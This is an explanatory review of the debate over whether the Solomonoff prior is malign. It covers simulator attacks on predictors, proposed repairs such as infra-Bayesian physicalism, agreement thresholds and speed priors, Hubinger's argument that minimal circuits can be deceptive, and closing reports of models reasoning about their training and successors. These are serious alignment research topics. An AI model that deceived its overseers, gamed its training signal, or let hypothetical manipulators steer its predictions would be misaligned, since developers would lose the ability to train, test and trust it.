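In August 2022 Charlie Steiner argued that the result depends on how many people use the prior. If only one person ever uses it, agents who look for users find that person almost as soon as they have found the universe, whereas a hypothesis based on physics must still include the information needed to locate the person among everything else. If everyone uses it, the agents have to choose among all of them and lose most of their advantage. More users make $Z$ larger in the earlier calculation.

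### Agents who cannot compute the prior

In August 2024 nostalgebraist questioned a step that earlier critics had mostly not challenged. In the argument, the agents search other universes for people who rely on the universal prior. But the agents live in a computable universe, so they can neither compute the prior nor simulate anyone who does. At best they can simulate people who use a computable substitute. The agents' behaviour affects the universal prior, since their program is one of its terms, but it may not affect the substitute.

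People who need predictions in practice don't want to wait while a program simulates billions of years of galaxies, so they would use a method that favours fast programs. Such a method gives almost no weight to the slow universes in which the agents live. The agents, nostalgebraist argues, therefore can't influence the practical predictors they are able to reason about, and they can't reason about the universal prior well enough to use the influence they have over it.

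The agents would also have to simulate themselves. A predictor that gives weight to their program must run it, so a simulation of that predictor contains the agents, who are simulating the predictor, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one outside it, so by the time the agents had simulated the moment at which someone reads their output, that moment would already have passed. They might be able to use inference to skip ahead, but then they would have to forecast a whole world over a very long period.

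One commenter answered that people often understand a selection process well enough to manipulate it without being able to reproduce it. For example, an expert who competes with nine others for a government's trust can guess what will impress the officials without having to recreate the government. The commenter therefore argued that it is reasonable to treat the agents as if they knew the prior and to correct for their errors later.

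In reply, nostalgebraist drew on applied mathematics, where ignoring a small term gives nearly the right answer in some problems but changes the answer completely in others, called singular perturbation problems. For example, a model of airflow that leaves out the thin boundary layer around a wing gets the forces on the wing wrong. nostalgebraist suggested that pretending the agents can compute the prior might be a mistake of this kind, because each simulated predictor contains a cruder approximation than the one outside it, and the errors may build up from level to level. The commenter pointed out that chess programs that model an opponent who is modelling them can treat the deepest moves as random and still play well.

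The commenter also suggested reflective oracles as an exact model of the situation. When a definite answer about a program would make itself false, such an oracle answers at random, with odds that make its answers consistent with the program's behaviour. This is a fixed point, much like an equilibrium in a game. Another participant doubted that such a fixed point could carry a message. If the agents look up their future and then do the opposite, the only consistent answer is a random one, just as the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is to play at random. If they do whatever the oracle predicts, many answers are consistent and nothing determines which one the oracle gives.

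The first commenter replied that rock-paper-scissors is a special case. If there are $2^{100}$ possible actions and only two fixed points, learning that the action is one of the two conveys 99 bits. The sceptic then claimed that an oracle is informative only about people who ignore it, but withdrew the claim after being reminded that ordinary equilibria narrow down what players will do even though each player's choice depends on the other's. The two agreed that a fixed point can carry information in principle. The malign argument needs a formal model in which agents use a fixed point to send a chosen message to a user of the universal prior, and neither of them had one.

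Later in the discussion, nostalgebraist asked whom the agents would be deceiving. If everyone lives in some computable universe and is trying to work out which one, the deceivers are in the same position as their victims. They would spend resources making the universal prior less reliable for beings like themselves, and they could all do better by leaving it alone. Another participant replied that some victims might be powerful but too naive to consider that a hypothesis could contain someone trying to manipulate them.

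### An argument without Solomonoff induction

David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the main argument without the universal prior. He imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity asks whether, in ten years, its President will approve of having gone to war with an alien civilisation or of having accepted the aliens' territorial demands. The ordinary evidence favours war. But the Oracle reasons that moments like this are easy to simulate, and that simulated ones may outnumber real ones by millions to one. It infers that the simulators want to influence real Oracles, and that their values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. Such simulators would show the President approving of surrender. So the Oracle honestly predicts that surrender will win approval,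 and real people act on the prediction.

Matolcsi finds two faults in this arrangement. The first is that the Oracle's probabilities differ from those of the people it advises, because simulators who care only about the Oracle need not simulate anyone else. The Oracle can therefore doubt that a farmer on the border exists, even though the farmer himself has good reason to doubt that he exists merely to fool an Oracle. The larger fault is that the people asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. Suppose there are a million simulations for each real crisis, and a billion times as much depends on the real decision. The chance that the crisis is real is then only about one in a million, but the real case counts for 1,000 times as much as all the simulations together. Someone who weighs outcomes by their importance should therefore act as if the crisis were real.

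If the universe is infinite, the Oracle can't count real and simulated moments, so it needs another way to weight them. The universal prior does this by giving more weight to moments whose universe and place in it can be described more briefly. The simulators then don't have to run many simulations, because one is enough if its location has a very short description. If tiny Turing machines turn out to contain no life, the argument can instead rely on simulators in universes like ours who run many simulations. An Oracle doesn't have to compute the universal prior either, since a reasonable guess about what other universes contain is enough. This avoids a large part of nostalgebraist's objection, but it requires assuming an Oracle that takes the simulation hypothesis seriously and cares only about what it will observe.

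Several commenters doubted that an Oracle could work out what unknown simulators want, since simulators could have almost any goal. Matolcsi replied that simulators of every kind would like humanity to hand power to an AI that works out the simulators' values and serves them. He had low confidence in the more specific claims about the simulators' motives, and thought none of this was likely to matter in practice, at least in the medium term.

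### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth, who studies Solomonoff induction, was one of the sceptics who commented on that post. He objected that informal estimates of description length are easy to get wrong. Less than five months later he partly reversed his position. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains that he used to regard the universal prior as a sound standard of reasoning. If it gave weight to a simulation, he thought, we should do the same, and it made no sense to call that an attack. Conversations at a conference, above all with the agent foundations researcher Sam Eisenstat, persuaded him that the prior leaves out something we know, which is that any predictor in our universe is a physical part of it. The prior does not favour data that reach a predictor over data from inside a star or a cloud of dust.

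Wyeth calls the universe of the people making predictions Predictoria and the universe of the simulators Adversaria. He had previously rejected the argument because a program for Adversaria must also specify which planet in Predictoria to imitate. He now accepts that the program can leave out most of this information, since Adversaria's inhabitants care only about places where someone makes decisions. He doesn't know whether this saves more bits than are needed to specify Adversaria's physics, but he argues that the difference can't be large. Adversaria's physics produces intelligent life, so a description of that physics and a few more bits should be enough to specify what intelligence is.

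He also quotes an argument by Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory, in which the two universes have the same physics and differ only in their starting conditions. Adversaria rebuilds Predictoria a trillion times. If each copy is about as easy to point to as the original, the copies together far outweigh it. The simulators can keep this lead by reusing the resources of a copy they have interfered with to build a new one that matches everything Predictoria has seen so far. In the comments, Wyeth denies that a trillion copies have a trillion times the weight of one. Picking one item out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which cancels the advantage of having more copies unless they are unusually easy to find.

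A full description of a simulated Predictoria must also specify when the simulators intervene. Fewer than $2^k$ moments have a description shorter than $k$ bits, so moments that are simple to specify become rarer over time. Wyeth concludes that Predictoria should eventually learn that it is not in this kind of simulation, as it passes these moments without interference. But it would learn slowly, and the fear of interference could affect its predictions for many years, especially around important events.

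Wyeth's remaining reservations are about how many conditions the argument requires. Adversaria must be simple, intelligent life must evolve there fairly early, and it must have enough computing power to run the simulations. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes and may have to coordinate with rivals they can't fully predict. Predictoria must be computable, and its inhabitants must be able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth now sees no obvious logical error in the argument, but he would guess that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

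Some commenters proposed a solution from decision theory, in which an agent refuses on principle to be influenced by simulators, who would then have nothing to gain from simulating it. Others replied that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply such a principle, and that malign hypotheses would already have shaped those beliefs. Another commenter proposed restricting the prior to programs below a fixed length and running time, for which a similar error bound holds. A critic answered that a treacherous program can also stay well within that error bound, and offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining why such bounds rule treachery out.

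The debate has since slowed down. In June 2026 *Malign Prior Arguments* still listed no post on the subject more recent than Wyeth's.

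## Proposed repairs and learned predictors, 2017 to 2026

A few months after Christiano's original post, Jessica Taylor worked through the first series of repairs in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, each meant to fix a fault in the one before. The setting is the earlier example of a person who thinks for a year in a sealed room. Here $x$ is the sensor data that the predictor has received so far.

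### Taylor's chain of repairs

Malign hypotheses benefit from the anthropic update, which Solomonoff induction can't make. The first proposed repair is therefore a naturalized inductor, a predictor that can make this update. It would treat itself as one physical object among others, consider all the inductors in the universe that have received $x$, and predict what they receive next. The intended hypothesis would then benefit from the update as much as the malign ones do.

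Taylor objects that aliens can build inductors too. They guess plausible values of $x$, construct many naturalized inductors, and feed each one $x$ followed by bits they choose, such as a message that would let them take over the humans' system. If 999 of every 1,000 inductors that have received $x$ belong to the aliens, an inductor that has no way to distinguish itself from the others assigns their message a probability of 99.9 per cent.

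Even if the predictor could learn to recognise and ignore simulations, the aliens could use some of the universe's many galaxies to build "zoos", real planets that resemble those on which life evolves naturally. Nanobots in each zoo would influence what the person in the room says.

A natural Earth still differs from a zoo in how much of the universe its inhabitants can affect, so the next repair weights inductors by the importance of the decisions that depend on them. If there were 1,000 zoos for every natural Earth, the natural Earth would have to count for more than 1,000 times as much as each zoo to outweigh them. Matolcsi later gave similar advice, to weigh outcomes by what depends on them. The difficulty, according to Taylor, is that someone must supply the measure of importance before the predictor has learned anything about the universe. If the measure overrates some region of space,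 the aliens can give their zoos access to that region. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the measure right and reported that Christiano was too.

A commenter replied that nobody has to write the measure by hand. An agent that has the correct utility function and chooses actions by their consequences will act as if it were on the natural Earth, because more depends on its choices there. But if the agent learns its utility function by watching a human teacher, the aliens can distort its predictions about the teacher. The commenter therefore divided the problem into two tasks: raising the true hypothesis's weight to roughly that of the malign ones, and acting safely while both still have substantial weight.

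### Hypotheses without bridge rules

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematical alignment researcher, has worked mainly on the first task. In a review of Xu's essay, Kosoy argued that the attack does not depend on Solomonoff induction. The attack needs a predictor that favors simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can reason well enough to work out what simulators in other universes would do. Kosoy calls a predictor with the second property Cartesian, because it draws a fixed boundary between itself and the world.

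A Cartesian predictor's hypothesis must include a bridge rule as well as the laws of physics, and the rule for a camera is long. The simulators can write their output into something like the spin of an electron, which takes far less code to locate. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a podcast interview, Kosoy supposes that this saves 100 bits, which would favour the simulation by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The 100 bits are illustrative, since nobody has measured the length of either rule.

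Kosoy gives another example of the problem that doesn't involve simulators. Someone throws a towel over an AI system's camera, and every pixel goes black. The system might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, after which a constant of nature changes. A physicist would find this absurd because the laws of physics don't refer to that camera. But a Cartesian predictor needs only a few extra bits to describe the hypothesis, because "all pixels black" is a very simple event in its own observations.

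Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism as a remedy. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. It replaces a single probability distribution with a convex set of distributions, and the agent maximises its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set. In the physicalist version, each hypothesis describes the universe from outside. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in the hypothesised universe where that code is running. It should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there. This search is part of the theory and is the same for every hypothesis, so no hypothesis needs the added complexity of its own bridge rule.

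Kosoy accepts that malign hypotheses would still exist, but thinks they would lose their astronomical lead. Christiano agreed that removing bridge rules eliminates one advantage, but argued that the agents would keep the other, which comes from concentrating on important decisions. Kosoy replied by asking what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true one couldn't. Kosoy also conjectures an agreement theorem, still unproved at the time of the interview, under which two physicalist agents in the same universe would converge on the same beliefs. If the theorem holds, an AI system could not conclude that it is in a simulation while its user, with the same evidence, concludes the opposite.

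Christiano and Kosoy came closer to agreeing on how such an agent should use its beliefs. Christiano said that any method that evaluates policies by their consequences seems fine, since malign hypotheses dominate predictions of the agent's experiences but not the things it values. Kosoy answered that the physicalist theory works this way and has no subjective expectations in the usual sense. This approach avoids the problem of Taylor's zoos only if the agent starts with the right values. Christiano warned that an agent that gets its values by predicting a human is open to attack again, with or without bridge rules.

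### Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

The second task is to act safely while malign hypotheses still have weight. A cautious predictor could act only when all its leading hypotheses agree, and otherwise ask a human. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, worked this out for a system that learns to act like a human demonstrator. (Cohen is the critic whose bit estimates appeared in the previous section.)

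Their imitator ranks hypotheses about the demonstrator by posterior weight. A hypothesis belongs to the leading set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it, and otherwise asks the demonstrator to choose. Suppose there are two leading hypotheses, one giving actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other giving them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator does A with probability 0.4, does B with probability 0.3, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining 0.3.

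If the true hypothesis is in the leading set, a malign one can't make the imitator do anything the demonstrator would never do. It can only make the imitator query the demonstrator, and the answer counts against it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. They also prove that queries become rarer over time.

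In their toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and the imitator has about half a million hypotheses about how the agent chooses. With $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 time steps, or on about 4 per cent of the roughly 12,300 steps when a client needed a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

The method depends on $\alpha$ being smaller than the true hypothesis's share of the weight. In the exchange with Kosoy, Christiano objected that such thresholds stop working when malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999 per cent of the probability, so the true hypothesis must be within about 30 bits of them. If the malign hypotheses lead by 10 bits, the true hypothesis has about one part in 1,000 of the weight, and a threshold of one in a billion keeps it in the set. If they lead by 30 bits, its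 share is $2^{-30}$, or about one in 1.07 billion, and it drops out. If the remaining malign hypotheses all serve the same agents, they agree on the false prediction, and the imitator acts on it without asking.

A lower threshold moves the limit. The toy example's $10^{-14}$ would tolerate a lead of about 46 bits. Kosoy's illustrative 100 bits would require a threshold below $10^{-30}$, and the imitator would then have to take seriously every hypothesis within 100 bits of the leader. Kosoy made the same point about pausing: a system that stops at every tiny conflict never does anything. The proven limit on queries also becomes useless. It bounds the sum of the cubed query probabilities by

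$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. For $w=2^{-30}$ and $\alpha=2^{-40}$, this is more than $10^{46}$ for each action. The true number of queries might be far smaller, and Cohen and colleagues don't know whether they can improve the bound.

They suggest first raising the truth's weight by letting the demonstrator act alone for a while. This works well when many hypotheses disagree with the truth early on, but badly when each rival agrees with the truth except at one later step, as malign hypotheses do. So the agreement rule can't replace a better prior, though it could be a good safeguard once something else has closed most of the gap in weight.

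### Penalties on time and size

A speed prior penalises a program for its running time as well as its length. In a common version, a program of length $\ell$ that runs for $t$ steps gets weight $2^{-\ell}/t$, so each doubling of the running time adds a penalty of one bit. A universe that needs $2^{200}$ steps to produce a civilisation would incur a penalty of 200 bits, more than the 128 bits in Xu's whole estimate. A simulation of our own universe from its beginning would also be heavily penalised, and Xu doubted that the penalty falls harder on universes with agents in them. A fast local model of the camera and its surroundings, which is what the user wanted, would probably get the most weight.

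Taylor nevertheless doubted that this would be enough, because a hypothesis could contain a compact procedure that reasons about how likely it is that Earth is in a zoo and predicts accordingly, without simulating the aliens and their zoos. A commenter objected that the procedure would still have to simulate the aliens to know what message they would send. Taylor's worry requires a way to predict the message without that simulation, and so does any reply to nostalgebraist's point that practical predictors favour fast programs.

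Christiano had left open whether the fastest way to solve a problem could involve deception. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger 2019) argues that it could, even though a deceptive program must spend time checking whether it is still being tested and an honest program can skip that check. The argument concerns minimal circuits, the smallest networks of logic gates that do a task.

Hubinger assumes that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit searches for a good policy and then runs it. Classifying an image from a given set of training examples might be such a task, since people solve it by machine learning. He also assumes that on one task in the set, the search finds a deceptive policy. He then combines the tasks into one large task whose starting state determines which original task comes up. Because the circuit must reach the same average score as before, the smallest circuit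 doesn't change, and it still runs the deceptive policy when the bad task comes up. The pressure for speed applies to the search and the policy together, so a quick search may settle on a simple but slow policy, which does not automatically have whatever safety the fast outer circuit has.

One commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would search, since writing the right policy directly into the circuit should be faster. Hubinger replied that this stops being true when there are enough tasks. For example, it is hard to see how a giant table of answers could beat gradient descent at finding the minimum of any convex function. Another commenter noticed that the proof uses neither a property of deception nor the assumption about search. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, some single task has a smallest circuit that misbehaves. Hubinger agreed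 that the proof is more general than it looks, but said that search is the reason to believe its premise. The result therefore depends on a doubtful premise. Hubinger concluded that a speed penalty can't be a complete solution but might still be part of one.

### Two claims about learned predictors

In Hubinger's argument, the dangerous policy comes from an ordinary search inside the circuit, not from other universes. This matters for learned predictors such as neural networks, about which people make two claims. One is that a sufficiently capable network would infer that simulators exist in other worlds and let them influence its predictions. The other, which doesn't depend on simulators existing, is that training may select a network that is itself an agent and predicts well because doing so serves its own ends.

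On the first claim, Taylor thought the network's structure matters. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in its input, much as a cellular automaton applies one rule to every cell. A large enough convolutional network can run the Game of Life, so it has the same problem as the universal prior. Without weight sharing, every step of computation needs its own parameters. To run a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells for 1,000 steps, such a network would need a separately trained rule for each of a billion updates. Taylor reports Christiano's view that networks without weight sharing are probably benign. This doesn't offer much reassurance about today's language models, since transformers apply the same weights at every position in a text.

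Christiano extended the argument to neural networks in 2020. He started from the premise that a random program is a poor prior. An intelligent agent who knew nothing about its own world could still find a better one by thinking, for instance by dismissing every hypothesis in which nobody exists to ask the question. A universal prior includes such agents among its hypotheses, so a predictor that uses it can learn about the world indirectly, by first finding an agent with a better prior. Suppose it takes 200 bits to specify the agent, but the agent's prior gives the data $2^{300}$ times as much probability as the direct hypotheses do. The indirect route then gets $2^{100}$ times as much weight as the direct one.

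Christiano thought that fitting a neural network also uses the wrong prior and might have the same result. The agent inside could have almost any goal, because many goals give it a reason to predict well while someone is checking. His preferred remedy, which he found plausible enough to pursue, was to give the outer system a prior so good that no agent inside could improve on it. He considered the danger a serious obstacle in theory but of unclear importance in practice. His argument supports the second claim more than the first, since the agent with the better prior need not live in another universe.

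Kosoy defends the first claim for neural networks and speed priors too, arguing that any powerful predictor must prefer simple explanations, and that assuming it will never be clever enough to think about simulators means relying on its weakness. Christiano doubted that this matters in practice, because a predictor much weaker than the agents in its hypotheses is wasting its resources. Kosoy answered that the predictor doesn't have to run the attackers, only to reason about what they would do, which can take little computation. Christiano granted that this case is less pathological, but thought it would still be better for the predictor to learn directly whatever those agents know.

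Another participant asked whether Kosoy would come to believe the attackers' story after spending enough time on such reasoning and, if not, why an intelligent machine would. Kosoy replied that the story is convincing only from the AI system's position, because simulators have a reason to target that system and little reason to target anyone else. This makes the first claim hard to test, because it concerns systems that rely on a chain of cosmological reasoning that humans, by Kosoy's account, have no reason to accept about themselves.

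### How closely trained networks approach Solomonoff induction

It is easier to study how closely trained networks resemble the ideal predictor. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks on the output of random programs run on a universal Turing machine. In theory, a network that minimises log loss on such data predicts as the mixture over those programs would. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review this work and later results. On sources simple enough for an exact Bayesian solution, trained networks match that solution almost perfectly. Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained on text, compressed image data to 48.0 per cent of its original size, compared with 61.7 per cent for the image format PNG. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), transformers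 predict the output of random programs better than other kinds of network.

The resemblance between trained networks and Solomonoff induction is limited. Grau-Moya and colleagues had to cap both the length of the programs and the number of steps they could run, so their data contain nothing from a program that simulates billions of years before it prints its first bit. Networks also depart from the ideal outside their training conditions. Transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols failed badly on sequences of 1,024, while the exact Bayesian method still predicted well. Genewein and colleagues attribute this to how transformers encode position. A network that resembles Solomonoff induction on ordinary data could therefore differ from it completely in the remote cases that Christiano's argument is about.

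Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much a small imperfection can cost. Let $\eta$ be the number of bits by which a learned predictor's total expected log loss exceeds that of the ideal mixture. On a source $\mu$, its total squared error is at most of order

$$K(\mu)+\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$$

and for infinitely many sources some predictor within the limit $\eta$ does this badly. Averaged over sources according to the prior, the extra error is only of order $\eta$.

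The proof picks a string that is very unlikely under the mixture and spoils the predictions that follow it. If the string has probability $2^{-40}$, replacing the next $N$ predictions with coin tosses adds at most $N\cdot2^{-40}$ bits to the average loss. An allowance of a hundredth of a bit therefore permits about 11 billion useless predictions in a row. The proof involves no agents and gives no reason to think that training would produce such a predictor. But it shows that a predictor can have an excellent average score and still fail completely after a rare history, as a treacherous predictor would need to.

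Li and Teng also show that if no source is more than $C$ times as likely in use as it was in training, the expected error is of order $\log C+C\eta$. Developers can reduce $C$ by adding training examples of rare but important cases, provided they know which cases those are. Christiano raised the same condition when Wentworth proposed removing malign hypotheses with training data.

### Networks with aims of their own

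The second claim is part of wider research on trained models that are themselves optimisers. Hubinger explains in an interview with AXRP (2021) that training selects a model for its performance, and that the model's goals may differ from the goal used to select it. An agent of this kind would have to take its own training into account, and recent models sometimes do so.

OpenAI describes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how its developers will test or reward it. By the end of one kind of reinforcement learning, this reasoning was so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training. The models could also be wrong about what earned reward. For example, a model might correctly recognise an alignment test but conclude that the test rewarded following every instruction, when the intended behaviour was to refuse dangerous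 ones.

*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* cites evidence that models sometimes adjust their behaviour because of how it will affect their successors, which they may describe as future versions of themselves.

These reports bear only on the second claim. They concern a model's own training and successors, and are not evidence that any network has reasoned about simulators in other universes. They are only partial evidence for the second claim, because a model that sometimes takes its training or successors into account has one of the abilities a treacherous predictor would need, but that ability alone does not show that the model predicts well to further its own goals.
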